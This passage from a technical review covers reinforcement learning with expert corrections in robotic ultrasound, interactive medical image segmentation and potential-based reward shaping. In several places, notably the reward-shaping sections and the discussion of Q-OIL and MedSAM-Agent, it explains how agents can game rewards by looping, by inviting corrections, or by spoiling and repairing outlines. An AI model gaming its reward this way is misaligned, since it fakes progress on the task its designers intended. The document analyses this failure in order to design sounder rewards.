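where the bracket equals 1 for a top-rated image and 0 otherwise. The researchers set $\eta$ to 10, so an image rated 5 earns 11 and an image rated 4 earns 0.8. The agent gets a little guidance on the way and a large reward for the best view.

At set intervals, the program pauses the robot so the expert can correct it. The expert presses a button on the robot's wrist that lets the arm move freely, then nudges the probe until the image reaches a rating of at least 4. Training then resumes from the same step with an updated policy.

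A nudge at one point says little about the rest of the movement, so the program spreads it along the path:

$$\Pi^c = \Pi^r + \mu\,\Pi^o(a^c)$$

Here $\Pi^r$ is the robot's planned path, $a^c$ the expert's correction, $\Pi^o$ the offset computed from it, and $\mu$ a scaling factor. The offset follows a minimum-jerk curve, which keeps the motion smooth by minimising the total squared jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). The curve is a fifth-degree polynomial in time, and its six coefficients are determined by the position, velocity and acceleration at each end. A 10 mm offset that starts and ends at rest reaches about 1 mm after a quarter of the time, 5 mm after half and 9 mm after three quarters. The robot then follows the new path and records the images along it, so one correction yields a series of states and actions.

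The coached agent trains on a reward with three parts:

$$r = w_u r_u + w_c r_c + w_\Pi r_\Pi$$

The image reward $r_u$ is unchanged. The coach reward $r_c$ gives a small bonus to states on the corrected path, and the trajectory reward $r_\Pi$ penalises abrupt changes in pose or force. The program adjusts the three weights so that the corrected path receives a higher reward than the original one.

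The corrected steps also go into a separate replay buffer. The program fits a simple policy to them, a bell curve over actions for each state, and adds a penalty for differing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s, \hat{\theta}^*)\big)$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves with the same spread, it is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the squared spread. If the agent typically presses with 10 newtons, the corrected policy with 14, and both have a spread of 2 newtons, the penalty is 2. If the agent increases its typical force to 12 newtons, the penalty falls to 0.5. Because the penalty weakens as the agent approaches the correction, the image reward mostly determines the final small adjustments.

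### Results of the coaching study

The researchers trained one uncoached policy and three coached ones, each for up to 200,000 steps. They then ran each policy in ten trials of 50 steps on two bladder phantoms. The second phantom was a version of the first with an added layer of gel. An image counts as good if the quality network rates it 4 or 5. The last three columns refer to the first phantom.

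| Corrections | Steps to convergence | Good images per trial, first phantom | Good images per trial, second phantom | Step of first good image | Position error | Force error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not reached by 200,000 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 45.0 | 32 mm | 8.2 N |
| Every 20,000 steps | About 150,000 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 35.3 | 23 mm | 3.5 N |
| Every 10,000 steps | About 120,000 | 15.3 | 12.3 | 19.8 | 11 mm | 2.5 N |
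| Every 5,000 steps | About 100,000 | 21.5 | 16.2 | 10.2 | 5 mm | 0.7 N |

The abstract reports that coaching increased the number of high-quality images by 74.5%, but the table shows a much larger effect. On the first phantom, the least-coached policy raised the count from 2.1 to 8.2, an increase of 290%. Raina and colleagues divided the gain of 6.1 by the coached count, 8.2, instead of the uncoached count. They did the same for the second phantom, and the 74.5% is about the average of the two results. For the probe errors, they divided by the uncoached figure, as is usual, so the percentages for image counts and probe errors are not comparable. With the most frequent coaching, the count on the first phantom rose about tenfold.

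The other headline figure, a 25% improvement in learning rate, compares 150,000 training steps with coaching to 200,000 without. Training stopped at 200,000 steps, before the uncoached policy had converged, so the saving in steps is at least 25%, but its exact size is unknown.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. The uncoached policy trained on the image reward alone, while the coached policies also had the coach reward and the penalty for abrupt movement. The study does not test these additions separately, so some of the gap could come from smoother movement. The differences among the coached policies are better evidence that corrections helped, because those policies used the same form of reward and still improved as corrections became more frequent. But the paper does not report the number of experts or whether the researchers repeated any training run, and reinforcement learning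 results often vary a lot from run to run.

Evaluating the agent by image counts is also circular, because one network supplies the state, the reward and the final count of good images, and its rating determines when a correction is finished. If the network rates some poor images highly, the agent can learn to produce them and the count will still rise. An expert also cannot teach the agent to find a better view than the network can recognise.

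The errors in position and force are a partial check, since they compare the probe with reference values. They fell sharply, so the coached robot was probably moving to the right place. However, the researchers measured them at the step with the highest reward in each trial, and the choice of that step again depends on the network. They did not have sonographers rate the final images blind, which would have been a more direct test.

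Even the best policy did not hold the view steadily. It found its first good image at about step 10 and produced 21.5 good images in the trial, or roughly half of the images from that point on. The study did not compare corrections with the same amount of expert time spent on demonstrations, so it is unclear whether corrections were the best use of that time.

### How people intervene

Raina and colleagues fixed the timing of corrections in advance, but people who choose when to intervene behave differently from most simulated experts. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The quality of the robot's latest action hardly predicted whether people would intervene. They tended to step in when the robot had not made progress for a while, and their corrections were often worse than ordinary human demonstrations.

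This is a problem for RLIF, which penalizes the step just before the intervention, because the real mistake may have come much earlier. In another test with four people and two simulated tasks, RLIF and HIL-SERL both failed to learn within the training budget. HIL-SERL's earlier success involved different tasks and a different budget, so the results don't conflict, but the failure suggests that HIL-SERL needs more practice or more careful supervision than some settings allow.

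The choice of simulated expert can also change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues built one that intervenes after progress stalls, and it produced the same ranking of six methods as real people did. Rankings from simulated experts that reacted to single bad actions, or intervened at random, agreed less well with the human ranking.

Q-OIL gives the agent a bonus for corrected steps, much like the coach reward. This may teach the agent to make mistakes that attract help, because a standard critic counts later rewards in the value of earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9, a bonus of 0.5 on a correction adds 0.45 to the value of the mistake just before it. Q-OIL avoids this by using two critics. One learns only the task reward and provides all estimates of future value, while the other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the policy. When the researchers merged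 the critics, success fell as they increased the bonus.

Raina and colleagues describe no such separation. Their bonus is less risky because it is given for positions on the corrected path, which the agent can reach without help, but value can still spread from those positions to the poor ones before them. They call the bonus small but don't give its size.

Researchers have also recently tried to make corrections less demanding. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026), a person edits the robot's path without having to watch continuously, and a program blends the edit in smoothly, much as the coaching system spreads a nudge. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect unproductive exploration and steer the robot back, which cut human interventions by 57% on manipulation tasks. Neither system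 has to judge an ultrasound image, which is much harder than checking whether a part is in its slot.

### From phantoms to people

Recent ultrasound robots have scanned volunteers, but they learned from demonstrations rather than from corrections during practice. The liver-scanning robot in *Beyond hospital reach* (2025) trained on 641 recorded sequences from a sonographer with more than ten years of experience, and the researchers tested it on a separate group of volunteers. The carotid robot in *UltraDP* (2025) also learned from demonstrations. Volunteers rated it well for comfort and efficiency in 24 questionnaires, but these ratings do not measure whether corrections help a robot learn.

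The main obstacle is that the agent practices on its own between corrections, for about 12 minutes at a time even with Raina and colleagues' most frequent coaching. *From Freehand Demonstrations to Autonomous Robotic Ultrasound* calls such trial and error impractical on patients. The developers of *RAG-RUSS* (2026) built a simulator from scans of 32 people because they judged it unsafe to collect all their training scans on volunteers, even for a system that learns from demonstrations.

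A sonographer could correct a virtual probe in a simulator like this, where the agent's mistakes would not hurt a patient. But a recorded volume does not deform or push back when the probe presses on it, so she could teach the agent where to scan but not how hard to press.

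## Correcting an outline by clicks: interactive segmentation

An agent that corrects outlines on stored scans can practise without any risk to patients. Segmentation means deciding which voxels of a scan belong to a given structure, such as a tumour. Doctors use the outline to measure the tumour or plan treatment, but drawing it by hand means working through the scan slice by slice. In interactive segmentation, a network draws the outline and the clinician clicks on its mistakes. The clinician places an "object" click on tumour that the network missed or a "background" click on healthy tissue that it included, and the network redraws the outline.

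A single round of interactive segmentation is an ordinary prediction problem, with an image and some clicks as input and an outline as output. Repeated rounds make it sequential, because each outline determines where the next click goes, and the response to a new click should not undo an earlier correction. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Boundary-aware Supervoxel-level Iteratively Refined Interactive 3D Image Segmentation* that methods that treat each round separately can fix an error and then make it again later. Reinforcement learning suits the problem because the agent maximises the total reward over all rounds.

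In most of these systems, the clicks are only inputs to a policy that has finished training, and they do not change its weights.

### Every voxel as an agent

For their system, IteR-MRL, Liao and colleagues shrank each scan to 55 × 55 × 30 voxels, or 90,750 in total. With six possible adjustments per voxel, a single agent controlling the whole scan would have to choose among $6^{90{,}750}$ combinations. Each voxel is therefore a separate agent that chooses only its own adjustment. The agents share one policy, a convolutional network, so each choice also depends on the surrounding voxels.

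The state of a voxel consists of four numbers: its brightness, its current probability of being tumour, and its values on two hint maps, which give its distances to the nearest object click and the nearest background click. Each distance is the sum of the changes in brightness along a path through the scan between the voxel and the click, so a voxel counts as close to a click in the same region of even brightness and far from one across a sharp edge.

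The action $a$ raises or lowers the probability $p$ by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, and the program keeps the result between 0 and 1:

$$p^{(t+1)} = \min\big(\max(p^{(t)} + a^{(t)},\,0),\,1\big)$$

The reward is the fall in cross-entropy, a measure of how far the probability is from the stored label $y$, which is 1 for tumour and 0 for other tissue:

$$r^{(t)} = X^{(t-1)} - X^{(t)}, \qquad X = -y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

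Suppose a tumour voxel starts with a probability of 0.3, so it lies outside the outline, which includes voxels above 0.5. Its cross-entropy is 1.204. After an object click nearby, the policy adds 0.4, raising the probability to 0.7. The cross-entropy falls to 0.357, and the reward is the decrease, 0.847. In the second round, the policy adds 0.2. The probability rises to 0.9, the cross-entropy falls to 0.105, and the reward is 0.252. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Liao and colleagues used, the return is about 1.09. If the voxel had been healthy tissue, the reward for the first move would have been −0.847.

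This reward for relative gain, a form of reward shaping, gives the agent feedback in every round. However, Liao and colleagues give an update rule that compares the critic's estimate with the mean reward over all voxels, so a voxel's wrong move can become more likely if the scan as a whole improved. Ma and colleagues later used each voxel's own reward in the update.

The simulated user made all the clicks in training and testing. It placed five clicks in each of five rounds and shifted each click by up to three voxels in every direction to imitate human imprecision.

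### Brain tumours and badly placed clicks

Liao and colleagues tested the system on 40 brain scans, starting from outlines drawn by another network. They compared it with two supervised methods, InterCNN and DeepIGeoS, which used the same basic network design. They also ran IteR-MRL with clicks at random positions, and with random noise in the hint maps so that the maps contained no information about errors. The table gives mean Dice scores in per cent.

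| Clicks | IteR-MRL | InterCNN | DeepIGeoS | IteR-MRL, noise in hint maps | IteR-MRL, random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.15 | 77.15 | 77.15 | 77.15 | 77.15 |
| 5 | 84.35 | 83.19 | 85.62 | 78.60 | 76.86 |
| 10 | 86.78 | 84.39 | 85.74 | 79.53 | 75.47 |
| 15 | 87.61 | 85.16 | 85.73 | 80.15 | 74.84 |
| 20 | 88.18 | 85.52 | 85.75 | 80.56 | 74.29 |
| 25 | 88.53 | 85.56 | 85.80 | 80.78 | 72.76 |

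DeepIGeoS scored higher after the first five clicks but hardly improved after that. With ten clicks, IteR-MRL passed the final scores of both other methods. This fits the argument for treating the rounds as a sequence, but part of the advantage came from small adjustments. When Liao and colleagues allowed only changes of 1.0, which turn a voxel fully on or off, IteR-MRL's score fell to 84.03, below both supervised methods. Its lead was also much smaller on prostate scans, where it scored 82.71 and InterCNN scored 82.14.

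The noise test separates the clicks' contribution from the effect of the network repeatedly revising its own outline. Revision alone added 3.63 points, about a third of the total gain, and informative clicks added another 7.75 points.

Random clicks produced worse outlines than no clicks, and the gap grew with every round. The policy had trained on clicks that nearly always marked an error, so it had probably learned to change the area around any click. Most random clicks land where the outline is already right, and changing it there creates new errors.

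Ma and colleagues repeated the test with their own system, BS-IRIS, which scored 90.81 with good clicks, 85.47 with none and 84.23 with random ones. Random clicks did much less harm than in the earlier test, but the two tests differed. BS-IRIS starts with a probability of 0.5 at every voxel instead of another network's outline, and its no-click test used blank hint maps instead of noise.

Even accurate clicks can make an outline worse at first. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) tested general-purpose outlining models on ultrasound images, starting from a box around the target and adding simulated corrections. It scored them by intersection over union (IoU), the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together. The first correction lowered mean IoU from 71.52% to 68.59% for MedSAM2 and from 73.14% to 66.60% for SAM2.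 Both recovered by the third click. Simulated users always continue, but a clinician who sees her first correction worsen the outline might give up before then.

Real clinicians click far better than at random but, as the PET study by Marinov and colleagues showed, less accurately than a program given the correct outline. Yet tests still rely on ideal clicks. *UniPro* (2026), for example, places each click at the centre of the largest error and describes this as the standard protocol. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues that simulated clicks leave out the time people spend searching through a scan and adjusting the display. Simulated clicks also cannot show whether people tire, or whether they accept a misleading outline because the system suggested it.

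### Boundaries and confidence

BS-IRIS makes two main changes to IteR-MRL, the first of which is to the reward. Most of the difficulty in outlining a tumour is at its edge, but IteR-MRL weights every voxel equally. BS-IRIS adds a boundary reward based on a weight $w$, which is 1 for voxels on the true boundary and falls to 0 for the voxel farthest from it. A voxel scores $+w$ while it is on the correct side of the outline and $-w$ while it is on the wrong side, and the reward is the change in this score. Correcting a voxel on the boundary gives a reward of 2, correcting one with a weight of 0.5 gives 1, and leaving either unchanged gives 0. A scaling factor sets the weight of the boundary reward relative to the fall in cross-entropy.

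The other change is that the program expands the clinician's click from a single point to the surrounding supervoxel, a group of neighbouring voxels that look alike. These groups shrink from about 100 voxels in the first round to 10 in the fourth, so clicks correct large areas at first and details later.

With 24 clicks, the original reward and single-point clicks gave a Dice score of 89.45%. The boundary reward alone raised it to 89.62%, supervoxels alone to 89.90%, and the two together to 90.81%. Supervoxels also made the system less sensitive to inaccurate clicks. When the simulated user missed its intended position by up to seven voxels in each direction, single-point clicks scored 86.53% and supervoxel clicks 89.68%. Ma and colleagues note that supervoxels may fit poorly when a tumour consists of small, scattered patches.

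The system reached a Dice score of 88% on brain tumours with 12 clicks on average, compared with 15 for IteR-MRL and 25 for DeepIGeoS. With 24 clicks in total, four rounds of six gave 90.81%, compared with 89.33% for a single round of 24 and 89.45% for 24 rounds of one. Ma and colleagues suggest that when a round has too many clicks, some are wasted on errors that other clicks already cover.

MECCA, a system that Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Interactive Medical Image Segmentation with Self-Adaptive Confidence Calibration*, developed, deals with moves in the wrong direction. If a tumour voxel's probability drops from 0.8 to 0.7 after a click, the voxel is still inside the outline and the Dice score does not change, but the network has moved away from the right answer. The researchers call this "interactive misunderstanding". To detect it, they trained a second network to estimate the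 confidence $c$, between 0 and 1, that a voxel's adjustment goes in the right direction. They then weighted the fall in cross-entropy by this confidence:

$$r = 0.8\,(2 - c)\,\big(X^{(t-1)} - X^{(t)}\big)$$

The drop from 0.8 to 0.7 raises the cross-entropy by 0.134. The resulting penalty is 0.118 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.192 at a confidence of 0.2. The weighting also increases the reward for correct moves where confidence is low, so training concentrates on difficult areas, mostly tumour edges. MECCA scored 90.29% on brain tumours, against 89.74% for BS-IRIS and 88.94% for IteR-MRL in the same comparison. However, Li and colleagues had cropped every scan to a box around the true tumour plus a small margin. In a clinic, someone would have to locate the tumour before the system could work this way.

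The confidence network also lets MECCA train on scans that have clicks but no stored outline. It infers a label for each voxel from the policy's adjustment and the confidence in that adjustment. When the policy raises a voxel's tumour probability, the inferred label is tumour if confidence is high and healthy tissue if confidence is very low. On these scans, MECCA trains only on voxels with a clear label. With full outlines for an eighth of the training scans and clicks for the rest, MECCA scored 87.14%, while IteR-MRL scored 84.36% using only that eighth. A program placed the clicks on the edges of the true tumours, so the scans treated as unlabelled still supplied information from their labels.

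Edge clicks are also hard for people to place. *MEOW* assumes that real users rarely click there, so its simulated user avoids edges. When Li and colleagues shifted MECCA's clicks by up to two voxels in each direction, its score fell from 90.29% to 88.75%.

MECCA uses its confidence estimates to suggest five regions where a click might help, so the user doesn't have to search the whole scan. Oncologists who tried the software took 74 seconds to place all 45 points, compared with 116 to 141 seconds using four other systems. The suggestions hardly affected accuracy in a separate test, so their main benefit is speed. The paper doesn't report how many oncologists took part or how accurate their outlines were, so it is unclear whether the faster sessions produced equally good results.

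### A model that places its own prompts

*MedSAM-Agent* uses a language model that also accepts images to do the clicking. The model receives the scan and the name of the target, such as "liver", and controls a separate outlining tool. In each turn it can draw a box, place a point on the object or background, or stop. The tool's outline is overlaid on the image in green, and the model uses it to choose the next action. The model never changes voxels directly, so it only has to learn where to point and when to stop.

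Training begins with behaviour cloning on about 449,000 simulated demonstrations. A program starts some demonstrations with a slightly displaced box around the stored outline and others with a point at the outline's centre, then clicks inside the largest remaining error. If a click doesn't raise the IoU by more than 0.04, the program tries another position, up to five times. The developers discarded demonstrations that ended below an IoU of 0.7. The remaining demonstrations are efficient but, like most expert demonstrations, contain few mistakes to recover from.

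Reinforcement learning follows, on 9,000 harder cases that had needed three to five rounds in simulation. The reward for a complete attempt is

$$R = 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.8\,\text{clip}\big(R_{\text{quality}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{improve}} - R_{\text{overshoot}} - 0.01\,R_{\text{cost}},\;0,\;1\big)$$

The format reward is 1 if the model both uses a tool and stops properly. Quality is the average of the final IoU and Dice score. The improvement bonus is the sum of all increases in IoU between turns. The overshoot penalty is the difference between the best IoU reached and the final one, and another penalty grows with the number of turns. The clip keeps the second part between 0 and 1.

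Suppose the first prompt gives an IoU of 0.60 and the second raises it to 0.75. If the model stops there, the quality is 0.804 and the reward about 0.84, counting one unit of cost per prompt. If a third prompt lowers the IoU to 0.70, the reward falls to about 0.76. Roughly half of the drop comes from the overshoot penalty, and most of the rest from the poorer outline. In use, the model has no reference outline for computing the IoU, so it must learn to tell from the image when another prompt would make the outline worse.

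The improvement bonus counts gains without subtracting losses, so the model could in principle increase it by making an outline worse and then repairing it. With these weights, doing so raises the total reward only if the IoU falls and recovers by more than 0.2, because the two extra prompts add a combined penalty of 0.02. The five-turn limit gives the model few chances to do this.

The developers trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. For each image, the model makes eight attempts, and the program compares each reward with the others in the group:

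$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

If the group's average reward is 0.76 with a standard deviation of 0.04, an attempt with a reward of 0.84 has an advantage of 2, and the model becomes more likely to repeat its actions. An attempt with a reward of 0.76 has an advantage of 0 and does not change the model. The method also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an action. If all eight attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the image, which is a reason to train on difficult cases where results vary.

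### How well the model does without a person

The developers evaluated the system on 21 datasets, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound images. The table shows average results with MedSAM2 as the outlining tool. In the last two rows, a program gives MedSAM2 a single prompt taken from the stored outline.

| Version | Mean Dice score | Turns per image |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.263 | 4.34 |
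| Reinforcement learning only | 0.678 | 2.23 |
| Simulated demonstrations only | 0.769 | 2.35 |
| Both | 0.794 | 2.11 |
| Both, without improvement bonus | 0.772 | 2.08 |
| Both, without overshoot penalty | 0.785 | 2.24 |
| Both, without cost penalty | 0.788 | 2.26 |
| MedSAM2 with a point at the true centre | 0.681 | 1 |
| MedSAM2 with a box around the true target | 0.876 | 1 |

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations, and reinforcement learning added 2.5 points. Removing the improvement bonus eliminated nearly all of that 2.5-point gain. The two penalties had smaller effects. *MedSAM-Agent* doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of about a point are weak evidence.

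Demonstrations helped most where the target was hard to find. On CT scans, reinforcement learning alone scored 0.401, compared with 0.720 for the full training. On X-rays, mostly of the lungs, both scored about 0.83. An untrained policy can find a lung by trial and error often enough to learn from the reward, but it will rarely find a small organ on a CT slice.

Overall, the trained model beat UniBiomed, the strongest earlier language-based system, which averaged 0.776, but UniBiomed was slightly ahead on CT and MRI. The comparison with a single correct box is more relevant to clinicians, and with MedSAM2 as the outlining tool, the box beat the trained agent by 8 points on average. *MedSAM-Agent* says that several turns of prompting beat even an ideal single prompt, but this holds for only some datasets, mostly with IMISNet, a weaker outlining tool.

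The gap was widest for small lesions. The agent scored 0.375 and the box 0.692 on breast lesions in contrast mammograms, and 0.523 and 0.773 on lung nodules. A radiologist's box would be less exact than one computed from the correct outline, but these results suggest that the agent's main weakness is finding the lesion, which a radiologist can help with in a single action.

### What is left for the clinician to teach

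No clinician gave feedback while MedSAM-Agent trained. The clinical knowledge came from the stored outlines, which determined the demonstrations, the filtering and the reward. If an outline is wrong, all three are wrong in the same way, and nothing later in training would reveal it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *IBISAgent* because, they explain, existing datasets contain only finished outlines, and hiring annotators again to record their clicks would be expensive. Their reward also gives a bonus for each click that lands on an error of the matching type. A clinician can start an outline and let IBISAgent complete it, but this again helps only with that image.

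*Temporally-Extended Prompts Optimization for SAM in Interactive Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) describes an intermediate design in which an agent learns to recommend which form of prompt the doctor should give next. The doctor then supplies the prompt and still decides where the lesion is.

A person's help improves future performance only if the training program learns from it. In *Enabling Autonomous Medical Image Data Annotation* (2021), da Cruz, Sierra-Franco and colleagues let a person advise a Q-learning agent while it learned to draw boxes around structures on X-rays. When the agent was uncertain, the person could choose its next move, up to five times per episode. One task was to locate the nipple in mammograms. Among agents that started from a pretrained network, the one with advice annotated 60 of 192 test images, and the one without annotated 6. For enlarged hearts on chest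 X-rays, advice raised the number from 25 to 38 of 64 without pretraining but lowered it from 37 to 32 with pretraining. The agents trained on only 31 images per task, and the researchers do not say whether the adviser was a clinician, so the study is weak evidence that expert advice helps.

Outside reinforcement learning, some systems update their weights as the user works. *You Point, I Learn* (2025) adapts an outlining network during and after each interaction, to improve its results on scans unlike its training data. In *IMVS*, Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026) train a small network on each outline the user corrects with a scribble, while a second network with fixed weights carries the corrected outline to neighbouring slices. Nine residents (doctors in specialist training) tested the system. They took 2.4 minutes per brain tumour scan, compared with 35.5 minutes when they copied each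 outline to the next slice and edited it by hand. The fastest tool with fixed weights took 2.75 minutes, so most of the saving does not depend on learning from the user.

In a further test, the full system needed 4 interactions per scan and reached a Dice score of 0.92, while a version without the small network needed 18 and reached 0.86. Removing the small network also removes whatever it could do before any updates, so the test does not show how much of the improvement came from learning from corrections. The updated weights carry over to the next scan, so a good correction can save work there, but a careless one can cause new errors. Reen and colleagues limit the damage by adding a penalty when some of the weights move away from those of a frozen copy.

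## Intermediate rewards: speeding up learning without changing the goal

An outlining agent can receive a reward in every round, but in many other tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that the agent receives one only after a rare event, such as reaching the target view. An agent with a sparse reward may never start learning. In the basic policy-gradient update, the change to the weights is multiplied by the return, so an episode with a return of zero leaves the weights unchanged.

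Random movement seldom finds a small target. A landmark-finding agent that steps at random through a block of 50 × 50 × 50 points, only one of which counts as the landmark, needs roughly 200,000 steps on average to reach it. If episodes last 200 steps, only about one in a thousand brings any reward. When the target is easier to reach, a sparse reward may only slow learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that turns crystals to a target orientation for X-ray measurements. With a reward of 100 at the target and −1 for every step, the agent learned more slowly than with rewards for each useful turn, but it eventually performed equally well.

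Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way, which can teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

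### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that estimates how close the state is to the goal. Each step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns its usual reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it, however good or bad the potential is. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that no other kind of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows how the environment works and what it rewards.

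To see why it works, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the start and end of the episode appears twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both copies are multiplied by the same power of $\gamma$, so they cancel. If the potential is zero where the episode ends, the total bonus is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever route the agent takes. The agent does not choose its starting state, so the bonus shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

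The potential must be zero when an episode ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero and a discount of 0.9, the agent receives 900 for the first ending and 109 for the second, so it prefers the ending with no actual reward. An ultrasound agent that can stop anywhere has a possible ending at every position, and the designer has to set the potential of each ending to zero.

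### Finding a landmark

Suppose a landmark-finding agent starts five steps from its target, with a discount of 0.9. If the potential is minus the distance, a move from distance $d$ to $d'$ earns a bonus of $d - 0.9d'$. Going straight to the landmark earns bonuses of 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, which add up to 5, the starting distance, after discounting. If the agent first steps away to distance 6, it loses 0.4 and then earns 1.5, 1.4 and so on down to 1.0, so the discounted total is again 5.

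If the agent also earns a task reward of 1 for arriving, that reward is worth 0.66 on the direct route and 0.53 after the detour. The direct route is therefore better by about 0.12, the same margin as without any bonuses. But with the bonuses, the agent can start learning before it ever reaches the landmark, because its first step earns 1.4 in the right direction and −0.4 in the wrong one.

Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for Q-learning with a table of values, these bonuses have the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the agent's initial values. A potential is therefore a first guess at how valuable each state is. The ideal guess is the true value under the best policy, but finding that value would require solving the task first. A poor guess can slow learning because the agent has to correct it.

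### Rewarding approach but not retreat

Suppose the designer instead gives 1 point for each step closer and nothing for a step away. Going straight to the landmark earns 4.75, including the reward for arriving. Moving back and forth between distances 5 and 4 earns a point on every other step, which comes to 5.26 after discounting over a long episode, so the best policy never arrives. Raising the reward for arriving to about 4 would fix this at a discount of 0.9, but a discount of 0.99 would require about 49.

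With the potential-based bonus, the same round trip earns 0.95, but it delays the rest of the journey. This delay reduces the remaining bonus from 5 to 4.05, so the agent gains nothing.

Penalising moves away from the target does not always stop an agent from gaining reward by going back and forth. The agent in *Partial Policy-based Reinforcement Learning for Anatomical Landmark Localization in 3D Medical Images* earns +1 if it gets closer to the landmark and −1 if it doesn't, regardless of how far it moves. This is safe if all steps have the same length. If an agent could choose between steps of 1 mm and 4 mm, it could take one long step away for −1 and return in four short steps for +4, gaining 3 without ending up any closer.

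Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared these kinds of bonus on a simple navigation task rather than on medical images. The agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. It sees only a 7 × 7 area around it, somewhat as a sonographer sees only one slice of the body. The researchers trained ten agents with each kind of bonus.

| Bonus | Average success rate over training | Agents that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
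|---|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward) | 0.56 | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 0.45 | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Potential from length of the open path | 0.84 | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
| Plain bonus for approaching | 0.00 | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |

Without a bonus, most failures came from agents that did not find the gap. The path-length potential leads agents through it, while the straight-line potential can lead them towards the lava. The path-length potential's advantage over no bonus was only just statistically significant here, but it was clearer when the researchers repeated the test with a 5 × 5 view. With the plain bonus, agents looped in nearly every test episode.

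The extra deaths occur because the potential is negative everywhere except at an ending, where it is zero, so an agent that steps into the lava immediately receives a large bonus. In the landmark example, any event that ended the episode at distance 5 would earn 5 immediately, compared with 1.4 for a step closer. The best policy still avoids such events, but an untrained agent has not yet learned to avoid them. A catheter agent would have the same problem if the episode ended whenever it pierced a vessel. The extra punctures would waste training time in a simulator and could damage the equipment on a physical phantom.

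Shaping can also hurt learning when the task is already easy. On a similar grid with a wall instead of lava and a 5 × 5 view, all ten agents learned the task without a bonus, but three of ten failed with the path-length potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar could not find the cause. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but not that training will find it.

### Rewarding the improvement since the last step

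Liao and colleagues' outlining agent earns the fall in error since the previous round. If $X_t$ is the error after round $t$, the undiscounted rewards add up to

$$(X_0-X_1)+(X_1-X_2)+\dots+(X_{T-1}-X_T)=X_0-X_T$$

The agent cannot change the first error, so it maximises this sum by making the last error as small as possible. It gains nothing by spoiling an outline and repairing it. With a discount, the sum becomes

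$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}(X_{t-1}-X_t)=X_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}X_t-\gamma^{T-1}X_T$$

and the errors along the way count too. With that agent's five rounds and discount of 0.95, the final error has a weight of 0.81, and the four earlier ones share the remaining 0.19.

Discounting therefore rewards early improvement, sometimes at the expense of the final outline. If the error starts at 1.2 and falls to 0.2 only in the last round, the return is 0.81. If it falls to 0.35 in the first round and stays there, the return is 0.85, although the final outline is worse. This trade-off may suit a clinician who often stops after a click or two, but not one who always finishes all five rounds. The effect was probably small, because most of the improvement on brain tumours came in the first round. If the reward had been the gain in Dice score, discounting would have reduced the total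 only from 11.4 points to 11.0.

The theorem's guarantee does not apply directly here, because it covers bonuses added to a separate task reward, and this agent's only reward is the gain. If a designer set the final potential to zero, as Grześ requires, and gave no other reward, every policy would have the same return and the agent would have nothing to learn. The gain reward works because the sum of the gains depends on the final error.

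The error therefore has to measure what clinicians care about, and cross-entropy does so only roughly. Raising a tumour voxel's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 moves it inside the outline, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the outline unchanged, yet both earn a reward of 0.405. Liao and colleagues chose this reward to make exploration more efficient, but they did not train the agent with any other reward, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

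Landmark agents often use the same kind of reward. Hu and colleagues describe an early agent whose reward at each step was the decrease in its squared distance to the landmark. Moving from distance 5 to 4 therefore earned 9 points, while the final step, from 1 to 0, earned only 1.

### Putting anatomy into the reward

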